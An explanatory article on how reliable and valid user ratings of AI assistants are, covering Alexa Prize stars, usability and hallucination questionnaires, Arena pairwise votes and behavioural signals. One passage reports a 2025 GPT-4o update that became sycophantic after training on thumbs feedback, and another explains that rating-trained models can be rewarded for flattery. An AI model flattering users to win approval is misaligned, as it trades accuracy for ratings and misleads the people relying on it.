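# Asking users to rate AI assistants: how reliable and valid self-report scales are

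## What users are asked, and how a rating scale is judged

A self-report rating is a score that a user gives to their own experience with an AI assistant. It may be a thumbs up or down on an answer, a number of stars after a conversation, or a set of responses to a questionnaire. Companies and researchers collect these scores to compare assistants, decide which version to release and train new models. Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists measured attitudes by asking people to place themselves on a numbered scale. Governments also use such scales to measure life satisfaction. According to the OECD (2025), close to 90% of its member countries were collecting this data in national household surveys by 2023.

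Self-report ratings differ from the scores of an outside judge, a person or model that did not take part in the conversation. Much of the research on AI assistants relies on outside judges who read transcripts, and their scores apply only partly to users.

### The instruments

The form of rating most people will have seen is thumbs feedback, the optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if a ChatGPT user presses either one, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic also collects thumbs feedback on its assistant Claude, though organisations that pay for the product can switch the buttons off.

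Some products show users a single question about a whole session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, occasionally shows the prompt "How is Claude doing this session?", which Anthropic's *Data usage* describes as a "simple product satisfaction metric". The company records only the rating unless the user separately agrees to share the transcript, and its policy is not to train on the responses.

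A questionnaire has several Likert items, which are statements or questions that people answer on a short ordered scale. An item might read "The assistant understood what I wanted", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researcher combines the answers into one score, as the System Usability Scale does with ten items.

### Stars after a conversation: the Alexa Prize

The star rating has an unusually well-documented history because of the Alexa Prize, a contest that Amazon launched in 2016. University teams built "socialbots", programs for open-ended spoken chat, and Amazon let the public talk to them through its voice assistant Alexa. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A user said "Alexa, let's chat" and heard a short introduction. Alexa then handed the user over to a randomly chosen bot without naming it. The user talked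 for as long as they liked, said "stop", and heard a request for a rating, then an invitation to comment freely.

Amazon asked users "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", and they answered with one to five stars. Amazon had planned to accept only whole numbers, but so many people said things like "three and a half" that it added fractions. For the semifinals, it checked every rating by transcribing it manually. Each user rated their own conversation. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, point out that most earlier work on chat without a set task had used separate raters.

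Amazon's target was a bot that could converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn at least 4 out of 5 from the people talking to it. User ratings stayed below that. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues) reports a best seven-day average of 3.71 at the end of the public feedback phase in 2020. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) reports a best seven-day average of 3.50 in 2023, when only a tenth of conversations lasted longer than about nine minutes. Johnston and colleagues think that public access to large language models had raised users' expectations of chatbots, so the lower rating does not show that the bots had got worse.

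The "4 out of 5" was also a composite score that came mainly from judges, who assessed other people's conversations with the bot. Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2022–23 contest required a composite of 4.0 for the million-dollar research grant, and two-thirds of the judged conversations had to last 20 minutes. Amazon could add the public's average to the composite, but only with the weight of one judge. Users had more influence in the semifinals, where the two bots with the highest public averages over the last 14 days advanced automatically, so the rules barred teams from rating their own bots or paying anyone else to.

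### What the scores are for

Amazon used the star ratings to compare bots on an anonymous leaderboard and to choose finalists. Early in the first contest, it also sent more traffic to the bots with better ratings, which gave their teams more conversations to learn from. Some teams also trained their bots on the ratings. Ram and colleagues report that the team behind the bot Alana used them to train the component that picked the best of several candidate replies, and that the MILABot team did something similar with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system to earn higher scores.

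Thumbs feedback has served the same purposes at a far larger scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had added thumbs data to the model's reward signals in training. It also looked at thumbs when it tested the new version on a small share of users, and launched the update partly because those users seemed to like it. Three days after completing the rollout, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism.

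### What the scale is meant to measure

Researchers call the thing that a scale is meant to measure its construct. With AI assistants, people often slide between four of them:

- Satisfaction is how pleased the user is with the session.
- Perceived helpfulness is the user's belief that the assistant moved their task forward.
- Trust is the user's willingness to rely on what the assistant tells them.
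- Actual helpfulness is whether the user ended up better off, for instance with a program that runs or a tax form without mistakes.

Actual helpfulness needs an outcome measure, which records what the user achieved or what happened to them without asking their opinion of the assistant. The four can easily differ. A user may be delighted with a wrong answer that they can't check, or irritated by a correct one that spoils a plan. The OECD distinguishes people's evaluations of their own lives from their reports of conditions that somebody else could observe, such as income. Users are the best available source on their own satisfaction, but they can be mistaken about whether a medical answer was correct. OpenAI separates these questions when it lists what it considers in training: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

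The Alexa question doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. It was about how willing users were to speak with the bot again, and a person can enjoy a novelty once without wanting to repeat it. The later rules describe the same five-star rating as a measure of satisfaction with the conversation, which is a different construct. Amazon also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate their own conversations for how engaging they were. Their average rating was 2.4, compared with 3 for users in general. The two groups were different people, so the question may not account for the whole gap, but Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that users grade more harshly when they have engagement in mind. Johnston and colleagues similarly warn against comparing socialbot ratings with those from Amazon's sister contests, because those contests used different prompts.

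### True score, bias and random error

A simple model of measurement shows what can go wrong between a user's experience and the number they give. In the version that Trochim sets out in *Measurement Error*, every observed score is a sum:

*observed score = true score + steady bias + random error*

The true score is what a perfect measure of the construct would show. Random error, such as the effect of mood in Trochim's example, pushes some ratings up and others down, with no consistent effect on the group. Steady bias pushes everyone's ratings in the same direction, as when traffic noise outside a classroom lowers the whole class's marks. In the Alexa Prize, a misheard number would count as random error. At the launch, every user heard in the introduction that universities were building the bots, which may have biased the ratings by making people more lenient.

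Four invented ratings show how the two kinds of error differ. Each user's true satisfaction is 3 stars, and something about the setting adds one star to every answer.

| User | True score | Steady bias | Random error | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 3 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Average** | **3** | **+1** | **0** | **4** |

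The random errors cancel and the extra star remains. This bot would reach Amazon's target of 4 although nobody's satisfaction was above 3.

Real errors seldom cancel exactly in four ratings, but their average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of ratings. Venkatesh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 stars across all bots, which is wide for a scale from one to five. At that spread, the average of 100 independent ratings has a standard error of 0.15 stars, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.015. Telling apart two bots that differ by a tenth of a star takes roughly 1,800 ratings each. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of ratings, enough to make random error manageable, but collecting more ratings does not reduce bias.

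How much the bias matters depends on how the ratings are used. If it is the same for every assistant, it cancels out when one average is subtracted from another. The first Alexa Prize seems to be an example. More than a thousand Amazon employees chatted with the same unnamed bots as the public and rated their own conversations for coherence and engagement. Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the employees' ranking of the bots and the public's, but the employees' average rating was 20% lower. The two groups would have picked much the same finalists but disagreed about whether a bot had reached a fixed score such as 4.0. The ratings alone can't be used to tell which group was more accurate.

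Comparing ratings from the same user also removes the effect of that person's habits, such as scoring every bot generously. Johnston and colleagues, who concede that the average rating "can be very noisy", also compared pairs of bots using only the users who had rated both. They counted how many scored one bot above the other and tested that count against an even split.

Subtracting one assistant's ratings from another's does not remove a bias that affects only one of them. If flattery raises ratings without making sessions any better, the more flattering assistant scores higher. Training makes this worse, because a model trained on observed scores is rewarded as much for raising the bias as for raising the true score.

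### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a score repeats when the thing measured has not changed. Researchers usually report it in one of three ways. Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to the items of one questionnaire rise and fall together. Test-retest stability is how closely the same people's scores match on a second occasion. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated, not from the raters or chance.

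Researchers can't calculate internal consistency for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or a single star rating, because each has only one item. Test-retest stability is also hard to measure, because the same conversation rarely happens twice and the company may have updated the assistant in the meantime.

The ICC needs careful reading, because a low value for single ratings can go with a dependable average. Suppose that the true averages of a group of bots have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, while individual ratings have the Alexa figure of 1.5. The ICC is then 0.3² ÷ 1.5², or 0.04. Only 4% of the variation comes from the bots, so one user's stars are almost worthless as a guide to which bot is better. For the average of *k* independent ratings per bot, the standard formula gives a reliability of

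*k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

which is about 0.81 for 100 ratings. Adding one star to every rating would leave both figures exactly where they were. High reliability is therefore no protection against a shared bias.

That is a question of validity, which is how far a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a reference work from three American professional associations, applies the term to a particular interpretation for a particular use and rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Under this approach, the Alexa stars could be good evidence of which bot people wanted to speak with again but poor evidence of which bot got its facts right.

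The chapter names two ways a measure can fail to capture its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out something important, as a helpfulness score would if its items covered only speed and politeness. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something extraneous affects the score. Delay can do this, and Johnston and colleagues describe it as a critical factor in how users rated the bots. A slow server is a fair reason for low satisfaction, but it distorts the score if the aim is to measure how well the bot converses, so the validity of the ratings depends on what they are used to measure.

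Bias is hard to detect from a single set of ratings. Trochim recommends using several measures of the same construct, preferably ones that do not share systematic errors. For AI assistants, these measures could include better questionnaires, users' choices between assistants, and records of what users achieved, but people disagree about which deserves the most weight.

One view is that a questionnaire with several tested items and a clear construct measures users' experience well enough to act on. Another is that evaluators should replace ratings with direct comparisons and evidence of what users do, because people are more consistent when choosing between options than when giving scores. The most sceptical view is that user approval is the wrong target even when measured well, because people can approve of answers that mislead or harm them.

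## The view that a well-built questionnaire works

Specialists in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, defend self-report on the grounds that only users can observe their own experience. A log may show that someone rephrased a request four times, but not whether they minded. In *Measuring and Understanding UX*, a dissertation on user experience, Perrig says researchers need survey scales because they can't observe such experiences directly and so have to ask.

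When answers mislead, these specialists first look for a fault in the questions. *Measurement practices in user experience (UX) research* (2024), a systematic review, followed repeated complaints that UX researchers misuse survey scales. Perrig adds that these researchers do not always know how good their scales are. A single star rating after a chat is one of the crudest of these instruments, so its failures are weak evidence against a careful questionnaire.

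### The System Usability Scale

John Brooke wrote the best-known usability questionnaire in 1986, while working on office software at the computer company Digital Equipment. His test users spent up to an hour on exercises without any help, and many were then too frustrated to finish a long form. Brooke (1995) explains in *SUS* how he made a short one. He collected 50 candidate statements and had 20 colleagues, from secretaries to systems programmers, use them to rate two programs, one known to be easy to use and the other almost impossible. He kept the ten statements that drew the most extreme answers. Half are favourable and half unfavourable, so that people have to read each one before answering.

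Suppose a user has just planned a holiday with an AI assistant and rates each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the rating minus 1 for a favourable statement and 5 minus the rating for an unfavourable one.

| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it frequently | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
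| 3. Easy to use | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 6. Too much inconsistency | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| **Total** | | **28** |

Multiplying the total by 2.5 converts the 0–40 range to 0–100, so this user's score is 70. Someone who ticked 5 for every item would score 50, as would someone who ticked 1 for every item, so careless agreement produces a middle score rather than a high one.

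*Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale* cites a survey of unpublished industrial studies in which the scale made up 43% of the questionnaires given after usability tests. The original evidence for the scale was thin. According to the HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of scales, Brooke's paper reported neither a reliability coefficient nor a test of validity. Brooke found strong correlations between the ten items (0.7 to 0.9, positive or negative). But he had chosen two programs as far apart in usability as possible, so almost any sensible statement about usability would have separated them.

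None of the ten statements is about whether the system's output is true. An assistant that was easy to use but invented train times could score 90. Brooke would probably not count that as a failure of the scale, because he meant it to measure only users' own view of the system. He distinguished satisfaction from effectiveness, which covers whether users complete their tasks and how good the results are.

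### Building a scale for chatbots

The System Usability Scale also has no statements about conversation. In *The Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Malizia and colleagues (2021) began developing a questionnaire for customer-service chatbots by working out what it should cover. A literature review gave them 27 qualities that users might notice, and a survey of 29 designers and users cut these to 17. After some additions and focus groups with 16 people, they had 14 qualities and three statements for each. These 42 statements were the item pool, the candidates from which researchers select the final scale.

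Next, 96 volunteers tried five chatbots each on set tasks and rated their sessions on all 42 items. To reduce the pool, the researchers used factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If people who feel that a chatbot understood them also tend to call its answers accurate, both items may reflect one underlying factor. An item's loading is the strength of its link to that factor, and items with weak loadings are candidates for removal. This left a 15-item scale with five factors: how easy the chatbot was to find, how well it functioned, the quality of the conversation and information, privacy, and speed.

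Factors that appear in one sample may be a fluke, so researchers check them on new data. In *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022) collected 1,292 questionnaires from 209 people about 26 company chatbots. Each person again rated their own sessions. One task was to ask the chatbot of the rail company Amtrak how much it would cost to store luggage during a stop in New York. The new data supported the five factors, but four items had barely acceptable loadings. Dropping them produced the current version, BUS-11. Because the researchers derived this version from the same data they used to test it, it needed another test on new data.

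The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary by similar amounts, it is roughly

*alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. BUS-11 has an alpha of 0.89, which eleven items reach with an average correlation of only about 0.42. By convention, 0.70 is acceptable and 0.80 is good. Adding more items of the same kind raises alpha even if they correlate no better.

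A high alpha doesn't guarantee that items measure what they were written to measure. The researcher Andrew Maul wrote survey items about "gavagai", a meaningless word, and still obtained high alphas. His respondents may have given the word a meaning of their own and answered consistently about that. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* accepts many of Maul's criticisms, including that alpha has important limitations, but disputes that his results discredit methods such as factor analysis.

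Researchers check whether a new scale correlates with an established one. Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues compared BUS-11 with UMUX-LITE, a two-item usability questionnaire, and found a rank correlation of 0.68, which is useful evidence that both concern satisfaction. However, the same people filled in both at the same sitting, so a good mood or a wish to be polite could have raised both scores. Comparing BUS-11 scores with task success would avoid this problem.

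BUS-11 also has a narrow scope. Its developers had not tested it outside customer service, and it has no items on enjoyment or personality because the people who helped build it did not think either mattered much in a customer-service bot. It would therefore miss a large part of what people like or dislike about a companion chatbot.

### The System Hallucination Scale

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) applies the ten-item format to hallucination, in which a language model fluently states things that are false or invented. The scale measures how reliable the output seemed to the reader. It has one favourable and one unfavourable statement on each of five topics: factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction.

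Answers run from −2 to +2. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the unfavourable answer from the favourable one and divides by 4. If a user agrees (+1) that the response was factually reliable and strongly disagrees (−2) that the model often made things up, the accuracy score is (1 + 2) ÷ 4, or 0.75. The overall score is the average of the five results and lies between −1 and +1.

To try out the scale, 193 people each spent 15 minutes with two of five assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek) and rated each session immediately afterwards, giving 386 evaluations. Trained students supervised the participants, who wrote questions whose answers they knew or could check, as well as trap questions, such as ones about invented people or impossible events. The scale's alpha was 0.87, and the form took about four minutes to complete.

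On the separate dimensions, factual accuracy averaged 0.34 and presentation only 0.09, a difference that a star rating would have hidden. In 44% of evaluations, the user agreed that the assistant had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, but in only 23% did the user agree that it had frequently produced false information. Users seem to have been bothered more by how hard the errors were to spot than by how many there were.

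The alpha probably overstates how reliable the scale would be in ordinary use. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the trap questions raise internal consistency by making good and bad sessions differ more than they normally would. They also report no retest and no comparison of scores with the actual accuracy of the answers. They propose such a comparison, and say that the scale would need a new name or structure if its scores correlated with expert fact-checks at less than 0.20.

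### Do the raters need to agree?

Müller and colleagues do not report agreement between raters, which they argue would be meaningless for a scale like theirs. Someone observing a session can report their own impression but not the participant's. Two people who disagree may both be right about how reliable the assistant seemed to them, especially if they asked it different questions.

This argument is a sound defence of the individual user's report, but it is less convincing for statements about the assistant's conduct. A librarian can check whether a model invented a source, and the plan to compare scores with expert fact-checks depends on outside checks of this kind.

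The argument also depends on what the scores are for. Müller and colleagues recommend them for comparing systems and following changes over time, and suggest at least 30 users per system. Such comparisons only work if people who used the same assistant give more similar scores than people who used different ones. Otherwise the averages differ only by chance. Some agreement between users, which the intraclass correlation measures, is therefore necessary, although a small amount can be enough when there are many users. The study had between 68 and 85 evaluations of each assistant, but the researchers pooled them and left the comparison to a companion analysis.

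Alpha can't replace that missing figure. Schmettow (2026), in *The Designometricon*, recalls reviewing a paper on a questionnaire for comparing school chairs. Every participant had sat on the same chair, so the answers could show which people were hard to please, but not whether the questionnaire could distinguish a good chair from a bad one.

*The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies* simulates people who differ widely in how readily they call a website cool, and websites that hardly differ in coolness. Averaging each person's answers over all the websites gives an alpha of 0.92, but averaging the answers about each website over all the people gives 0.07. The scale would look excellent in a validation study even though it would be useless for choosing a website.

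Real data in the same work are more encouraging. Participants looked briefly at pictures of homepages or robot faces, without using the products, and answered items from eight existing scales. All eight scales ranked designs more consistently than they ranked people. For a scale of beauty, consistency was 0.97 for designs and 0.57 for people. Three of the eight still fell below 0.70 for designs. A conventional alpha may therefore understate how well a scale compares products, as well as overstate it. When Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 26 chatbots as the units instead of the people, the five-factor model fitted much worse. They attributed this to the small number of chatbots, which is plausible, but it remains unclear whether the five factors describe differences between chatbots.

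### Running the whole experiment twice

A more direct test is to have new users rate the same assistants and see whether the ranking holds. Earlier live evaluations had gone badly. The organisers of ConvAI2, a chatbot contest, discarded their live ratings after finding many conversations senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, blamed the evaluation procedure for such failures and designed a better one.

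The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker picked a topic and sent a bot at least ten messages. Workers then rated their own conversations, though they were chatting for pay and had no problem to solve. They marked their agreement with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting", on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. Only the two ends of the scale had labels, because the researchers suspected that labels such as "okay" and "good" in between make ratings less consistent.

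Every worker talked to six bots in random order. Five were genuine, and the sixth gave random replies with some words replaced. Ji and colleagues kept a worker's ratings only if the worker scored the genuine bots significantly higher than the sixth. In the first run 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second 139 of 248. The check catches workers who rate every bot highly, and it doesn't require workers to agree with each other.

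The researchers then standardised the scores to remove differences in how people use a scale. They subtracted each worker's average from that worker's ratings and divided the result by the worker's standard deviation. A 70 from a worker who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20 becomes +1, and so does a 90 from a worker who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10.

The overall scores from the two runs correlated at 0.969 across ten bots. Correlations for single statements ranged from 0.65, for how robotic the bot seemed, to 0.96, for its fluency. When the researchers tested each pair of bots for a significant difference, the two runs led to the same conclusion 82% of the time. Each run cost no more than $250. The ratings also showed that giving a bot a persona, a few sentences about who it was supposed to be, did not make people like it more.

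This is good evidence that users' ratings can be repeatable. Standardising seems to have contributed little, since the raw scores already correlated at 0.959. The bots' wide range of quality helped more. Average raw scores ran from about 29 to 52 out of 100, and a high correlation is easier to get when some bots are much worse than others. Among the six best bots in the first run, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.82, and the second- and third-placed bots changed places in the second run. Assistants of similar quality would be a harder test. A company also couldn't easily require its customers to talk to a broken bot before accepting their ratings.

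### What averaging can do

Ji and colleagues care more about averages than single ratings, because averaging largely cancels out random errors. The figure of 0.81 for 100 Alexa ratings comes from the Spearman–Brown formula. This has the same form as the formula for alpha, with the number of raters in place of the number of items and the reliability of one rating in place of the average correlation.

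Suppose that a single rating has a reliability of 0.2. One-fifth of the variation comes from differences between the assistants, and the rest is noise. Averaging leaves the first part alone and divides the noise by the number of raters. With ten raters, reliability rises to 0.71. With 100, it is

100 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 20 ÷ 20.8 ≈ 0.96

This answers the common complaint that users disagree too much for their ratings to be useful, as long as the errors are independent. The errors would not be independent if, for example, everyone rated one of the assistants during the same slow afternoon.

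The formula covers only random error, so any lasting difference between assistants counts as signal, whatever its cause. Suppose half of that one-fifth reflects how useful the assistants are and the other half reflects how charming they are, and the two are unrelated. The reliability of 100 ratings is still 0.96, but their average correlates with usefulness at only √(0.1 ÷ 0.208), or 0.69. An unlimited number of raters would raise that to just 0.71. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the problem, because the same charm would influence a second group of users.

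## The view that comparisons and behaviour should replace ratings

Critics of ratings argue that evaluators should instead let users choose between assistants and record what users do. Even on a questionnaire with many items, users have to turn an experience into a number for each one. To give a 4, a user has to decide what a 4 means and keep to that meaning in every later session, whereas choosing the better of two answers requires only the two answers. Users also lose nothing by ticking a score carelessly, but they spend time when they come back the next day, and they risk breaking a working program when they put an assistant's code into it.

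### Choosing and scoring over time

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) report in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* that users in Amazon's internal studies had a clear order of preference among conversations they had given the same score. Asking users to compare conversations captures that order directly.

Better evidence comes from Arena, a public website until recently called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type their own prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5%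 to 23.3%.

The share of "both are bad" votes, which are an absolute verdict, drifted over time, so a company watching only that verdict would have thought its unchanged model was getting worse. Visitors' choices between the two answers hardly changed in 2024, the year that accounts for 92% of the votes. Among votes that picked one answer over the other, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. That share had fallen in 2023, but the data for that year cover few votes and a small set of early models.

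### Turning stars into comparisons

Liang and colleagues used star ratings from the 2018 Alexa Prize, which users had given to their own conversations with the winning bot, Gunrock. The researchers selected 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films. They argued that Alexa users are neither paid nor trained to rate consistently, so their ratings are biased and vary between users. Of the selected conversations, 44% had the top score of 5, and an expert who reviewed 50 of these gave 27 a lower score. The large share of 5s is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because people who stay for ten turns probably enjoyed the conversation more than most users did.

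Two researchers with experience of chatbots then read 403 pairs of transcripts and picked the conversation in each pair that would make them more likely to return if they were the user. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83. In about a third of the pairs, the conversation with more stars from users was not the one the researchers picked. This disagreement fell from 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the two ratings differed by one star to 16% when they differed by four.

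The researchers replaced scores with comparisons and also replaced users with trained outside judges, so either change could have produced the higher agreement.

Liang and colleagues then built CMADE, a program that predicts which of two conversations gave the better experience. No user had compared two conversations, so they paired conversations rated by different users. If one user gave 4 stars and another gave 2, the first conversation counted as better. They then cleaned the ratings in three stages.

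They began with features, the numbers a program uses to represent a conversation. They copied each real conversation, replaced one line with a random line from elsewhere, and trained the early language model BERT to tell the original from the copy. In one copy, a user names a Spider-Man film and the bot replies with a remark about Scarlett Johansson. This stage used no ratings, and it produced similar features for conversations that flow in similar ways.

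The second stage smoothed the ratings. For each conversation, the researchers found the 50 with the most similar features and replaced the user's rating with the average rating of those 50. If a user gave a 5 but the 50 similar conversations averaged 2.6, the program trained on 2.6. This assumes that users feel much the same about conversations that flow in similar ways.

The third stage used Shapley values to find and remove confusing ratings. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, in which each player's share is the average amount by which they improve every possible team. Here the players are rated conversations, and the winnings are how well a predictor built from them reproduces the experts' choices on 200 of the pairs. If adding a rating improves one set's result by 2 points and worsens another's by 4, its average contribution is −1 and the stage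 removes it. Trying every set is impossible with thousands of ratings, but a shortcut for nearest-neighbour predictors calculated the values in less than five seconds. One rating identified this way was a 5 for a conversation in which the bot failed to recognise Harry Potter and then "super man", and the user broke off.

Liang and colleagues tested the program on the other 203 expert-labelled pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

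| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict the stars as one of five categories | 58.1% |
| Predict the stars as a number | 64.0% |
| Learn from pairs, without cleaning | 73.0% |
| Learn from pairs, with the 200 expert pairs added | 74.9% |
| Smoothing and Shapley values, without the learned features | 76.4% |
| Learned features and smoothing | 83.7% |
| All three stages | 89.2% |

Switching from numerical ratings to pairwise comparisons raised accuracy by nine points, and cleaning the ratings raised it by another sixteen. But the experts' choices determined both which ratings were noise and which predictions were right, so the 89.2% measures agreement with two experts on pairs they found clear enough to decide. If a user enjoyed talking to a clumsy bot, that user's rating would count as an error.

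CMADE is now mainly of historical interest, since evaluators can collect choices from users themselves. The most similar current system is AutoEvals, which Arena launched in July 2026. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), AutoEvals ranks assistants with reward models (programs that predict which answer people will prefer) based on millions of users' choices.

### From votes to a ranking

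Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports players. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each assistant has one score, here *a* and *b*, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B is

*P(A beats B) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))*

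CMADE used the same formula to turn its scores for two conversations into a probability.

Suppose 100 users compare assistants A and B, and 64 choose A. The odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78, and the difference *a − b* is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.58. Arena scales this difference so that 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, which puts A about 100 points ahead. If B leads a third assistant, C, by another 100 points, the model predicts that A will beat C in 76% of votes, even if nobody has compared them. This lets Arena rank many assistants without testing every pair equally often. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an assistant needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena ranks it.

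The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 1,100 and 1,000 predict the same votes as scores of 600 and 500, so no number of votes can show which pair is right. A and B might both be excellent, or they might both fill in most tax forms wrongly, with users preferring A because it writes more clearly. A star rating is meant to distinguish these cases.

Chen and colleagues calculate from Arena's data that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet visitors called both answers bad in 19.4% of votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rising standards. Whatever the cause, a company that saw only the ranking would not know that visitors rejected both answers in about a fifth of votes.

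The formula also forces all assistants into a single order, so it can't represent a circle in which users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Fang and colleagues point out. A more practical problem is that it underestimates how decisively users choose between versions of one model, by a factor of 1.37 in the 1.8 million Arena votes that Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They reason that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard order, but a company deciding whether to replace an old version should compare the two directly rather than infer the result from their scores.

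### What users do

Most users of AI assistants still see one answer at a time instead of voting between two side by side, and few press a button to rate it. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions on a Chinese AI assistant, along with 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for programmers, found thumbs feedback on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns.

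Behaviour is therefore plentiful, and users produce it for their own purposes, not for an evaluator. The difficulty is in knowing what it means.

| Signal | Favourable reading | Unfavourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Returning the next day | The last session was useful | Habit, or an employer who provides nothing else |
| Continuing the conversation | Interest | The task is still unfinished |
| Copying the answer | The user is about to use it | The user is about to check it elsewhere |
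| Editing the answer | It was good enough to build on | It was too faulty to use as it stood |
| Rephrasing the request | A useful answer prompted a better question | The assistant misunderstood |
| Sharing the answer | Admiration | Complaint |
| Leaving | The user had what they needed | The user gave up |

Hong and colleagues give sharing as an example of such ambiguity. Conversation length is also ambiguous. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, examined 378 programming conversations and found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and turned to correcting errors. They inferred satisfaction from public logs rather than asking the users. Still, a company that rewarded length alone could end up rewarding an assistant for writing faulty code.

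Researchers often rely on ratings to decide what a behaviour means. Hong and colleagues treat a very quick reply to a long answer as a sign that the user only skimmed it, and they set the time limits by studying what users did before pressing dislike. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) considers several signals for training, including whether a user returns the next day. It chooses a heart emoji, which is a rating scale with only one point, because it is common enough, correlates with long-term satisfaction and is easy to interpret.

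### Testing behaviour against stars

A large recent test used another Amazon contest, in which Alexa guided people through recipes and household repairs. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30,000 conversations that the researchers collected with their assistant over 12 months. Users rated their session from 1 to 5 in more than 5,000 of these conversations, and the researchers compared the ratings with 39 features of each conversation.

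The user's progress through the task correlated most strongly with ratings (a rank correlation of 0.26), followed by starting and completing a task (0.24). Longer user utterances went with lower ratings (−0.14). People who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.05 from people who never started one. But a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ranked ratings, so progress is a weak predictor of the rating for an individual session.

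Supporters of ratings can take this as proof that behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction, while critics can argue that the star ratings are the poor measure. If only a fifth of the variation in ratings reflected how satisfied people were, even a perfect measure of satisfaction would correlate with the ratings at just √0.2, or 0.45. The study doesn't show which side is right, but it does rule out simply replacing the stars with any one of these signals. It also weakens the case for treating experts as the standard of truth, as CMADE does. Three annotators who read 100 of the transcripts agreed with each other much more closely (0.70) than with the users (0.24).

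Some relevant behaviour happens after the chat ends, so a chat log can miss whether the answer worked. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a very small study, eight people rated their own conversations and later rated 71 of them again. Some changed their scores after running the code or cooking the recipe.

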